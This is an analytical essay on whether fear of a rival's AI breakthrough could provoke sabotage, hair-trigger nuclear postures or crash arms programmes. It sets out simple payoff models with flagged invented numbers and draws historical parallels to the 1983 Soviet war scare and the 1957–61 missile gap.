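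The result depends on the assumption that attacking a peaceful rival is profitable. Suppose that retaliation and lost trade cost a country 1.5 points when it sabotages a rival that has held back. Sabotage is then worth 2.5 against a peaceful rival, less than the 3 points for restraint, so two countries that trust each other can both hold back. But if $s$ is the probability that the rival will choose sabotage, restraint is worth $3(1-s)$ and sabotage is worth

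$$2.5(1-s) + 2s = 2.5 - 0.5s$$

Restraint is better only while $s$ is below 20 percent. A country that is 80 percent sure of its rival's good intentions is therefore already close to attacking, and the rival, knowing this, has reason to become less trusting. In this version neither country gains by exploiting the other, but mutual suspicion can lead both to sabotage.

Root's more complicated games made matters worse (see the earlier discussion of reputation), except for a version that counted the accumulating dangers of AI itself, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology to others. These dangers could make cooperation attractive, because both countries would suffer from them. A related RAND paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), similarly finds that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived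 risk is larger. In its model, which has no option to attack, countries tend to accelerate when being first seems worth more than the added risk.

Such games help identify which assumptions matter, but they can't be used to estimate how likely an attack is, because the modeller chooses the payoffs. Both RAND models also treat AGI as a prize that affects the whole economy, so they apply poorly to a dispute over one military programme.

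### From general AI to a single capability

Most of this work is about what a state would do to avoid complete domination. That fear is usually out of proportion to a narrow AI system. A submarine tracker would not let its owner govern China or Russia, so Delaney's first claim would be far less likely to hold. If the probability of that claim fell from 70 to 10 percent (an invented figure) and that of the second stayed at 60 percent, the chance of serious sabotage would fall from 42 to 6 percent. The second claim would probably become less likely too, since few governments would risk a war to delay a sonar programme by six months.

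The exception is a capability that seems to threaten a country's entire deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues say that single "superweapons", such as a system that makes the ocean transparent, could upset the balance of power, and *Against racing to AGI* also accepts that specific capabilities might give a decisive advantage. For a state that relied entirely on submarines, a believable report of a system that could find them could be nearly as frightening as a report of AGI. But such a state, like Britain in the earlier model, would probably be too weak to gain by attacking.

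A threatened state also has better alternatives to force when the feared AI is narrow. The remedies for a submarine tracker, a network intrusion or a broken cipher are known, and each costs less than a war, so a government can more easily wait if it believes they will arrive in time. Nobody knows what would protect a country from a superintelligent enemy, so preventing its creation can seem the only safe course. Even for AGI, though, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) favours resilience over stopping a rival's progress.

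The record of attacks on nuclear programmes is most misleading about targets. Osirak was a single reactor that took years to build and was easy to find from the air. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on superintelligence offering similar targets, since they expect it to need enormous data centres. A program that recognises submarine noise needs far less computing power, and a navy could train it in an ordinary building. An algorithm is an even harder target, because there is nothing to bomb before someone discovers it and almost no way to destroy it afterwards.

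A preventive attack would also be hard to time. Israel could watch the Osirak reactor being built and choose a date before it started up. But a state usually learns that a rival has found a new way to break a cipher only after the discovery, when it is too late to prevent it. It can then only punish the rival, protect itself or strike the forces that would exploit the discovery, and such a strike would start a general war.

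Some objections to sabotaging AGI projects apply equally to narrow systems. Intelligence on rival projects is just as unreliable, and no clear threshold separates a useful sonar program from an intolerable one. The finding that a leader is more likely than a laggard to attack applies less well. A navy that alone could track submarines would struggle to keep that monopoly by bombing its rivals, because they could develop similar software in places it did not know about. Because AI leads are short, it would also have to keep attacking.

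These reassurances all depend on a clear line between narrow and general AI, and that line may not stay clear. OpenAI observes in a paper on international security that general systems are taking over work that specialised ones used to do. If a rival's best submarine tracker runs on the same model it uses to write software and plan logistics, an attack on the tracker is also an attack on the rival's main AI programme, and the rival would probably respond accordingly. A government could also persuade itself that a good sonar program was an early stage of AGI.

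The most plausible attacks over a narrow system are therefore small, deniable attacks on its physical parts, such as cutting the cables of seabed hydrophones or sinking drones that carry hydrophones. States could do this without killing anyone, and the owner might blame a fishing boat. But during a crisis, the owner would see the loss of sensors as the first step of a larger attack. A state that could not find or destroy the feared system could only try to protect its ability to retaliate, and the quickest way to do that is to prepare its missiles for launch on warning.

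## Hair-trigger nuclear postures and the Soviet fears of 1983

Governments put missiles on a hair trigger when they doubt the missiles would survive an attack. In the late 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling explained how such doubts could start a war that neither side wanted. He imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would be happy if the burglar left. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same thing.

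### How fear lowers the threshold for striking first

Between nuclear states, the danger depends on how much worse it is to be struck first than to strike first. Suppose that a state loses 65 units if it strikes first, because the enemy will retaliate with whatever survives. If the enemy strikes first, the state loses 70 if its own nuclear forces survive and 100 if they do not. If nobody strikes, it loses nothing. (These figures are invented.) Let $p$ be the chance it gives to an enemy attack and $L$ its loss from one. Waiting then costs $pL$ on average, so striking first costs less when

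$$p > \frac{65}{L}$$

A state that trusts its forces to survive should strike first only if it is more than 93 percent sure of an attack (65/70). A state that thinks the enemy can destroy its forces should strike first if it is more than 65 percent sure (65/100). The calculation uses only the state's beliefs, so if a government wrongly concludes that a rival has found its submarines, its threshold falls from 93 to 65 percent even though the submarines are as safe as before.

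Even a suspicion lowers the threshold.

| Chance the state gives to its forces being exposed | How sure of an attack it must be to strike first |
|---|---|
| 0% | 93% |
| 25% | 84% |
| 50% | 76% |
| 75% | 70% |
| 100% | 65% |

Lowering the threshold for striking first to 65 percent can be dangerous even though few leaders would ever be that sure of an attack, because the enemy can make the same calculation. If it knows that the state feels exposed, it has more reason to expect an attack and to strike first, which gives the state more to fear. This loop soon stops when both sides trust their forces to survive, because each would have to be almost certain of an attack before striking. If both feel exposed, one frightening report in a crisis is more likely to lead one of them to strike.

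Overconfidence also lowers the threshold for striking first. If a state thought its own AI could cut its loss from striking first to 30, it would strike when it saw a 43 percent chance of being attacked, even if its forces were safe. In the wargame with 580 players, such overconfidence was more dangerous than fear.

### Launch on warning, delegation and Perimeter

Instead of striking first, a state with exposed forces can launch on warning, so that its missiles leave their silos before the enemy's warheads land. In the example, its loss from a real attack would fall from 100 back to about 70, which removes most of the reason to strike first. But a convincing false alarm would then start a war. The state would save 30 in a real attack and lose 65 by launching in error, so the posture is worthwhile only if a real surprise attack is more than about twice as likely as a mistaken launch. This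 calculation leaves out the possibility that the posture deters the attack, which is the main argument for it.

In November 1979, American screens falsely showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning computers. Officers had time to check the radars and satellites directly, and they found no missiles. A state that expects only a few minutes' warning may not have time for such checks.

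A government can also delegate launch authority, so that killing the leaders does not prevent retaliation. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower approved instructions that let some senior commanders use nuclear weapons if an attack had cut them off from Washington. Delegation removes the need to decide within minutes, but it increases the number of people who could launch by mistake. If ten commanders each had an independent 1 percent chance of launching by mistake in a severe crisis, there would be nearly a 10 percent chance that at least one did. A commander who has lost contact with the capital also can't easily tell whether the cause is a nuclear strike or a communications failure.

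The Soviet Union went furthest towards automatic retaliation with a system called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. Leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it lost contact with the high command, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets. These would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers considered leaving out the officers but kept them.

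Perimeter made it safer for Soviet leaders to wait when a warning was doubtful, because retaliation would follow even if the attack was real and killed them. The risk of error shifted to the sensors and the officers, because an accidental explosion combined with a communications failure might look like an attack. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so the system did nothing to discourage an American strike.

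### Why Soviet leaders felt exposed

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, is the fullest official account of the fears behind such systems. The board reviewed hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. The report stayed secret until 2015.

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union had over 7,000 strategic nuclear weapons, but many were vulnerable to a surprise attack. About 95 percent of the missiles in silos could launch within minutes, but no bombers stood ready on runways, and only 15 to 18 percent of the missile submarines were normally at sea, where the Americans were following them. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack the surviving forces could deliver about 1,500 warheads, a quarter of the 6,100 that Soviet war plans called for. That was still far more than enough to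 devastate the United States. Soviet planners felt exposed partly because they wanted enough weapons to fight a war rather than only to deter one.

The Soviet command system was another weakness. According to the board, probably no more than three politicians could authorise a launch, and in a surprise attack the general secretary might have to decide alone, in ten minutes at most. Three general secretaries died between November 1982 and March 1985, all after long illnesses. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, published articles that seemed to hint that the military should receive launch authority in advance, but the board found no evidence that it did. If the leaders had failed to act, the missiles would have stayed in their silos, a gap that Perimeter later filled.

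New radars and satellites had just raised the Soviet Union's warning time for American land-based missiles to about 30 minutes. Then NATO prepared to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany in late 1983. By Soviet calculations, a Pershing II could reach Moscow with about eight minutes' warning, and a KGB cable gave flight times of four to six minutes to distant Soviet targets. The threat to Moscow alarmed Soviet leaders most, but the missile could not reach the city from its planned bases. Its range was 1,800 kilometres, while Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500.

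Soviet officers also feared American computing. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study for the CIA, recounts a private conversation between Ogarkov and an American journalist in March 1983, just after President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles partly from space. Ogarkov said that small children in America played with computers, while some offices in the Soviet defence ministry had none. He thought the Soviet Union could never catch up in modern weapons without an economic revolution, and wondered whether that would require a political revolution.

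Western analysts thought the Soviet Union was ahead. The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?* (2015) quotes a 1983 Australian intelligence assessment that Moscow had superiority in land-based missiles. According to the assessment, Washington thought the Soviet Union could destroy virtually all American missiles on the ground with only part of its force. Each side could therefore see its own build-up as an attempt to catch up and the other's as preparation for a first strike.

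The Soviet armed forces responded by shortening their launch times. Before 1980, missile submarines on duty had to be able to fire within four hours of an order. By sometime between 1982 and 1985, they could do it in 20 minutes. The navy ordered boats under repair to be ready in 48 hours instead of eight days, a deadline some junior officials considered unrealistic. Bomber crews practised taking off on warning. In January 1983 Moscow added a special alert condition for a surprise attack already in progress.

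### How RYAN turned small signs into evidence of attack

The KGB ran two linked projects under the name RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. One was a computer model that tracked Soviet strength relative to America's. The other was a worldwide search for signs that NATO was preparing to strike.

The board reported that the model went into use in 1979 and contained 40,000 weighted elements. These elements reportedly represented the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees fed it new data, and the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, received monthly results. The model fixed American power at 100.

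| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | Below this, dangerously inferior |

The model could at best measure which country was stronger, not whether American leaders wanted a war. Its users inferred the risk of war from relative strength by assuming that a United States with decisive superiority might attack. Since the data included the Soviet budget, workforce and currency reserves, Soviet economic decline could appear in the results as a growing risk of nuclear war. The weights were also judgements, but the output was a single number, which the board suspected especially appealed to Soviet leaders, nearly all of whom had trained as engineers.

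The danger line resembles the threshold in the model of preventive war. The board said the program was meant to warn when Soviet strength had fallen so far that a preemptive attack might be justified. But the board found no evidence that the Politburo had tied any military plan to the score.

The KGB began searching for signs of war in 1981, when its head, Yuri Andropov, told his officers that the United States was actively preparing for one. Fischer traces the method to the German invasion of 1941. Stalin had received many accurate warnings and explained them away, so his successors told their spies to assume the worst. They also kept an old preference for indirect clues. Before the invasion, Soviet intelligence had watched mutton prices in occupied Europe because it expected the German army to buy sheepskin coats for a winter campaign, but Hitler planned to win before winter and did not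 buy any.

RYAN's clues were similar. KGB officers in London had to watch slaughterhouses, banks, post offices and government windows lit late at night. Moscow also wanted to know whether the price paid to blood donors was rising, although British donors are unpaid. The list for the United States included movements of gold, jewellery and rare paintings.

Most of these things happen often in peacetime. The KGB's final list, settled only in 1986, had 292 indicators. If each had a 5 percent chance of appearing in any fortnight for an innocent reason (an invented figure), about 15 would appear every fortnight on average, even if no attack was being prepared. An analyst who collected only the positive signs would therefore always have many to report.

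The reporting rules for Soviet intelligence stations made these fears worse. From February 1983, stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks even if they had nothing new. Reports of no warning signs could have served as evidence against an attack, but Moscow rewarded alarming news. In March 1984 it praised the London station for reporting a local campaign for blood donors. That month the station also cabled Moscow a British newspaper's story about a cruise missile exercise, describing it as "of strategic importance".

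Reports usually reached Moscow without their context or exact source, so headquarters could not easily tell a spy's discovery from a newspaper article. If several stations had read the same article, their reports would have looked like independent confirmation. The board described a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which leaders' anxiety produced more reports, which made them more anxious. The political officers working on RYAN in London did not believe an attack was imminent, but they sent what Moscow wanted. The East German spy chief Markus Wolf also did the work, though he called it a "burdensome waste of time" in his memoirs.

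### The false alarm of 26 September

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet officials thought it was a spy plane, and Reagan called the attack an act of barbarism. Less than four weeks later, a new Soviet satellite system gave a false warning of an American missile attack.

The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false. He later explained that the system showed only five missiles, too few for a real first strike, and that ground radars had detected nothing. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably triggered the alarm. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles stresses that the General Staff accepted Petrov's conclusion straight away. If its officers had been expecting an attack, they should have been much harder to convince.

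This is good evidence about that night, since the warning was specific and the time to decide was short. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, suggests that the episode may reveal more about stability in a crisis than the better-known exercise that followed. But the officers had a particular reason to doubt the warning, because the satellite system was only a year old, and they might have trusted a system with a better record.

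### Able Archer

From 7 to 11 November NATO held Able Archer 83, part of an annual series of exercises in which headquarters practised ordering the use of nuclear weapons. In the scenario, Soviet forces had invaded Western Europe and used chemical weapons. The 1983 exercise tested new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and participants sent messages that simulated raising forces from normal readiness to a general alert. Some American aircraft also taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

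A real attack might have started in the same way. Soviet plans assumed that NATO would use a large exercise as cover, and the Soviet Union had done this itself before invading Czechoslovakia in 1968. The Soviet response, as the board described it, included several unusual steps:

- Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them.
- Air force units suspended all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.
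- Some aircraft went on round-the-clock alert at 30 minutes' notice, with targets assigned.
- Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, many more than during earlier Able Archers.

On 8 or 9 November the KGB also sent a telegram asking its stations in Western Europe to report on an alert at American bases, though there was no such alert. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, the telegram suggested the supposed alert might be the start of a countdown to nuclear war.

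Leonard Perroots, intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness. A matching American alert would have looked like confirmation to any Soviet officer who suspected an attack. The board later judged that the officers in charge had done the right thing by instinct, since nobody had told them that Moscow might be afraid.

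### Did Moscow expect an attack?

Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders in the early 1980s seriously feared that the United States might someday launch a first strike. They also disagree about whether those leaders thought in November 1983 that a strike might be days or hours away.

The board accepted the first claim. It was more careful about the second, writing that military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" but that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge. Fischer also thinks the general fear was real, and calls the Soviet response "panicky but not paranoid". But he doubts that Able Archer was a near miss, and suspects that it made a bigger impression on the White House than on the Kremlin. Miles rejects the second claim outright and much of the first. Drawing on archives across the former Warsaw Pact, he argues that Soviet leaders worried about future American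 superiority and accidental war, not a planned attack.

The two sides interpret much of the same evidence differently.

| Evidence | Case for a serious fear of attack | Case against, from Miles |
|---|---|---|
| RYAN | It sent alarming reports to leaders who were already anxious | It was still a research project, and few officials trusted it |
| Aircraft alerts | Some units were preparing to strike or retaliate | They were a limited response to NATO's exercises, with no general alert |
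| The KGB telegram | Moscow suspected that the exercise hid an attack | No copy has turned up, and Gordievsky may have misread a rumour |
| No Politburo discussion of Able Archer | Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was gravely ill, and few members handled security | The Politburo held an emergency meeting over the airliner despite his illness |

Miles has strong evidence about what Moscow's allies knew. East German officers had accurately described Able Archer's scenario beforehand and noted that its nuclear phase did not reflect NATO's real view of the world situation. Their best spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war. The Czechoslovak report on the exercise was just over a page long. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence had told the East Germans that the central decisions about RYAN had not yet been made. Andropov had said in 1981 that the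 Americans were preparing for war but not willing to start one.

Miles writes that the alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear weapons, which is the opposite of what a frightened government would do. The board said only that the alert was apparently over by 11 November. Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed* (2017) used a declassified US Air Force report to correct the historian Gordon Barrass, who had given the dates of the exercise as 2 to 11 November.

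Much of the dispute is about which records deserve more weight. The board relied on American and British intelligence, which could detect aircraft on alert but had little information about discussions in the Kremlin. Gordievsky saw KGB cables but had no access to the General Staff. Miles has documents from Moscow's allies and later interviews with Soviet officials, but historians still cannot freely use the KGB's archives, and retired officials may play down an embarrassing panic. Fischer, however, quotes Sergei Tarasenko, a former Soviet diplomat who recalled seeing a secret KGB paper in late 1983 reporting that the United States had prepared everything for a first strike and could disable Soviet command centres.

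The evidence is easier to reconcile if precautions require much less certainty than an attack. In the example, a state with exposed forces strikes first only if it is 65 percent sure that the enemy will attack. A commander might load weapons onto aircraft when the chance of an attack seems to be only 2 percent, because doing so does little harm if the fear proves false. The alerts therefore show that somebody in the Soviet military took the possibility seriously, but not that the leaders were close to striking. Miles's evidence makes it unlikely that they were. It is weaker evidence against Soviet fear of an attack, since a government can fear an attack in general and still recognise a familiar exercise.

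### How Washington reacted

In two estimates in 1984, American intelligence agencies stated confidently that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent war, and attributed the talk of war to propaganda. The board criticised this certainty more than the conclusion. It wanted analysts to list each plausible explanation, estimate how likely it was, and then judge how much harm wrongly rejecting it would do. Even if propaganda had been the most likely explanation, ignoring a real fear could have done far more damage than ignoring a bluff.

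Reagan took the fear more seriously than his agencies did. On 18 November 1983 he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about an attack that the United States ought to tell them nobody intended one. After reading a later CIA report, he asked his national security adviser, "Do you suppose they really believe that?" He adopted a more conciliatory tone in early 1984. Fischer thinks the main reasons were probably the coming election and polls showing unease about Reagan's anti-Soviet rhetoric, though British reports based on Gordievsky's information seem to have helped.

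Torigian points out that the belief in a near miss, true or not, was part of the reason Reagan sought a steadier relationship with Moscow. If Miles is right, Reagan overestimated how close the Soviet Union had come to panic, and this mistake made war less likely. Wrongly believing that a rival is frightened can make a state more careful, whereas false beliefs about a rival's weapons tend to make it more aggressive.

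### Where the likeness to AI holds

Soviet leaders in 1983 faced a richer rival with better computers, and they could not tell how far its lead would grow. They overestimated the range of the Pershing II missile, much as a navy today might overestimate a submarine tracker from its test results. Soviet leaders also worried about losing the time or the means to retaliate, as a state today might if it feared for its submarines or its launch orders.

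RYAN's computer model is an even closer parallel, because states could now use AI to search for signs of attack. A modern program could analyze millions of messages and images instead of a few hundred reports. Its conclusions would still depend on what its designers assumed about the enemy's motives, and on whether agencies sent it context or only alarming fragments.

A better warning program could be more dangerous in one respect. Distrust of computers was widespread in 1983, and it may have helped Petrov and the General Staff dismiss the false alarm. Suppose instead that a program gives a false alarm once in 27 years, while a real surprise attack comes once in 270 years. Ten of every eleven alarms would be false, but most officers would serve a whole career without seeing an alarm, and they might find it very hard to overrule the program when it raised one. A promise to keep people in charge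 of launch decisions would help only if they had the time and confidence to disagree with the program.

The comparison is weak in other ways. Moscow feared a general shift in power that included new missiles, a missile shield, a hostile president and its own economic decline. One narrow AI system would rarely cause so much alarm by itself, especially when relations were calm. The Pershing II was also visible. Governments announced its deployment, crowds protested against it, and spies could find its bases.

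Warsaw Pact spies in 1983 could reassure their governments that no nuclear attack was imminent, because many people would notice the preparations for one. A missile strike planned with the help of AI would also need such preparations, so a well-placed agent could still report that nobody was getting ready for war. But that agent might not learn of malware hidden in a command network or a new way to break a cipher, because neither requires a rival to move any missiles.

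## Crash programmes and the missile gap

Governments that fear a rival's breakthrough spend money on a crash programme more often than they attack or put their missiles on hair-trigger alert. A crash programme is usually lawful, because states may arm themselves as they like unless a treaty forbids it. It also brings contracts and jobs, and voters seldom punish a leader for preparing more than was necessary.

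A government needs much less certainty to justify a crash programme than an attack. In the two-period model of preventive war, attacking was worthwhile only if the state was more than 60 percent sure of the breakthrough. Suppose a crash programme costs 20 units and would prevent a loss of 1,000 if the breakthrough happened. The programme is worthwhile if the chance of the breakthrough is above 2 percent. At 5 percent, it prevents an average loss of 50 and leaves the state 30 better off. However, this calculation assumes that the rival does not react. If the programme raised the chance of an equally damaging war by 3 percentage points, the gain would disappear.

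### How two mistaken sides arm each other

If two rivals have 100 missiles each and both overestimate the other's arsenal by half, each thinks it faces 150 missiles and builds until it has 150. Each then estimates the other's arsenal at 225 and builds to match. A third round takes both to about 338. After $n$ rounds each side has $100 \times 1.5^n$ missiles, although neither wanted more than equality.

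Accurate intelligence after the third round would come too late to undo this, because each side would by then face 338 real missiles, more than twice the 150 it first feared. Both sides would still reach 338 if only one overestimated by half and the other counted correctly but insisted on equality, though it would take six rounds instead of three.

The numbers rise because each side wants to match the other. If each were content with half of what it thought the other had, each would want only 75 missiles and neither would build any. A state can be content with half if it cares about how many of its weapons would survive an attack rather than about which side has more.

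### Sputnik and the estimates

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. On 4 October the same type of rocket put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The United States had not yet done either. In November a panel that President Eisenhower had asked to study early warning and civil defence gave him the secret Gaither report, which warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. The warning quickly reached the newspapers. According to We Are The Mighty, a popular military website, two of the scientists involved had used the floor space of Soviet factories to estimate a worst case. They calculated that the Soviet Union could build at least one missile a day if it gave most of that space to rockets and used it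 as efficiently as Americans would.

American analysts had recently made a similar mistake about bombers. Bird and Bird's CIA collection, *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, reprints an account by the journalist Fred Kaplan. American observers counted 28 long-range Bison bombers at the 1955 air show, where the same aircraft may have flown past twice. US Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed, and official forecasts soon predicted 500 long-range bombers within a few years. CIA economists then noticed that the tail numbers ran from 10 to 14 and from 20 to 24, but never from 15 to 19, which showed that the factory was making bombers in batches of five, not ten. The bomber forecast collapsed around the time of Sputnik, and in Kaplan's account the Air Force applied the same figure of 500 to missiles.

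The National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' joint forecasts, took four years to come down. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) identifies the December 1957 forecast as the largest overestimate.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs expected by mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | As many as 500 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 on launchers |
| August 1960 | About 50 (Army and Navy) to about 200 (Air Force) |
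| June 1961 | 50–100, though the Air Force said at least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers, as a count of the existing force |

Later analysis put the real number at four. The February 1960 forecast was still largely in force during that year's presidential election, and its errors grew with the Air Force's dissent.

| | Actual launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
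| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Even these forecasts did not imply that the Soviet Union could disarm the United States. In the United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, most agencies judged that the Soviet Union would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 to be very confident of severely damaging the American bomber bases. It would still have to expect retaliation from bombers already in the air, submarines, aircraft carriers and some protected missiles. They saw no sign of the crash programme that such a force would require. The head of Air Force intelligence disagreed, because he thought the Soviet Union wanted "decisive military superiority" and would not let the expense stop it.

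### Why the estimates were wrong

The Soviet missile worked, but it was a poor weapon. Crews could not store its fuel in the rocket for long, and each launch site needed enormous support facilities. Soviet leaders seem to have decided in 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better design. American analysts saw successful tests and assumed that large numbers would follow. A foreign analyst could make the same error about a submarine tracker that a navy tests successfully but never builds in quantity.

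Politicians made the error worse by comparing the number of missiles the Soviet Union could build with the number the United States planned to build, as the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* explains. Comparing what each side could build, or what each probably would build, would have shown a smaller gap or none. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that the estimates now showed what the Soviet Union probably would build. This was an improvement, but Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the administration had changed its "yardstick". The previous defence secretary had said that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States, so a lower figure looked politically convenient.

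Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake. He boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and in February 1959 he announced that mass production of ICBMs had begun. CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. When Khrushchev's son asked him why he exaggerated, he explained that the number of missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power. Fearon describes this incentive to misrepresent one's strength.

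Like the Air Force, American companies gained from high estimates, because a large Soviet missile force meant orders for them. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, a former Air Force colonel who worked for the company that built the Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests. The CIA had counted only six ICBM tests, and Lanphier knew that an American missile needed at least 20 before it was ready for service. He decided that the CIA must have missed most of the tests, though the low count could also have meant that the forecast was too high. A committee under an Air Force colonel looked for the missing tests and found none.

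The Army and Navy gave lower estimates, which were closer to the truth. According to Kaplan, few people at the CIA or in the Air Force took them seriously, partly because the Army and Navy were competing with the Air Force for money. An agency's interests can therefore do harm even when its estimate is good, because they give others a reason to discount it.

Analysts also gave too little weight to what they had failed to find. The CIA recalls that they reasoned that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean there was none. That reasoning holds for a small force but much less well for a large one. If spy planes had photographed a quarter of the places where missiles might be (an invented figure), they would have had a 75 percent chance of missing a single site, but only a 0.3 percent chance of missing all of 20 sites scattered at random.

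Roland Inlow, the CIA's chief missile analyst, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, whose activity should have been hard to miss. In April 1960 an interagency group reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational ICBM site anyone could confirm, as an analyst recalled in NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, answered such findings by arguing that the Soviet Union was hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries, an argument that could have supported any number of missiles.

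The error was avoidable. British analysts had very similar evidence but made more accurate estimates of Soviet ICBMs, mainly because they started from different assumptions. Their estimates of the medium- and intermediate-range missiles that threatened Britain were relatively poor for most of the period, but their success with ICBMs makes it hard to blame the American mistake on Soviet secrecy alone.

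Eisenhower was more sceptical than his critics. When talk of a missile gap spread in 1958, he had an aide find out what had become of the supposed bomber gap, and the answer made him doubt the missile gap too. He also had photographs from the U-2, a secret spy plane that flew over the Soviet Union, but he could not mention them in public or even to Symington.

Senator John F. Kennedy made the gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign and accused the administration of "gambling with our survival". In *Of myths and missiles*, Day writes that the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, briefed Kennedy on Soviet missiles that July, contrary to the common story that nobody told him the facts. Day adds that Kennedy could still legitimately side with the Air Force, because large parts of the Soviet Union had not yet been photographed.

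### How Corona and a spy ended the gap

The American agencies had to show that missiles were absent from a country covering a sixth of the world's land, and each U-2 flight could photograph only a strip of it. Eisenhower stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 sent to photograph suspected missile sites, and the United States never resumed the flights.

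Corona, a secret satellite programme, replaced the U-2 flights. Its satellites dropped their photographic film back to Earth in capsules. The first fully successful flight, in August 1960, came on the fourteenth attempt and produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were less sharp, but they covered far more ground.

In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet military intelligence colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, said that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM force barely existed. Analysts also had Corona photographs from that summer, which showed that many suspected sites had no ICBMs or were still at an early stage of construction. Evidence that the Soviet Union was testing newer missiles helped explain why it had deployed so few of the old ones. On 21 September US intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between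 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, although the Air Force still expected a rapid build-up.

### What the gap left behind

By that time the United States was well ahead. Its first ICBM had become operational in September 1959, and the country never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap, according to the Arms Control Association. After Sputnik, the United States had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, according to Bird and Bird. In February 1961 Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* described plans for nine Polaris submarines with 144 missiles by the end of 1963, and for 500 Minutemen, a new land-based missile. Kennedy, by then president, soon tripled the rate of Polaris construction and doubled the capacity for producing Minutemen.

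It is unclear how much of this build-up the false estimates caused. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the gap helped set patterns in the arms race that outlasted the Cold War. In a review, the CIA concluded that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and gave more weight to Sputnik, the Soviet tests and the public comparisons. The CIA had some reason to be lenient towards its own forecasts, but Sputnik would probably have alarmed Americans whatever the agency had forecast.

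The false estimates explain the haste of the build-up better than its final size. Before Sputnik, Eisenhower had thought that 20 to 40 long-range land-based missiles would be enough. Most of the plans Time described must have come from his administration, since Kennedy had been in office for only a few weeks. So even a president who doubted the gap had agreed to hundreds of missiles. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara settled on 1,000 Minutemen after the agencies had corrected their estimate. The commander of the bomber force had wanted 10,000, and Congress also wanted a large number. One adviser later explained that 1,000 was a round figure. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, the White House adviser Carl Kaysen pointed out, with little effect, that the plans rested on an exaggerated estimate and could provoke a Soviet build-up.

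Khrushchev's boasts had helped produce the American lead he was trying to conceal. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official told businessmen in Virginia that the United States had tens of thousands of vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons. Reeves writes in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* that the speech was really meant for Khrushchev. A year later Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, and historians commonly say he did so partly to make up for Soviet inferiority. By 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,600 ICBM launchers in service or under construction, and the United States had 1,054. The American build-up was not the only cause of the Soviet one, since Penkovskiy had warned in 1961 that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles anyway.

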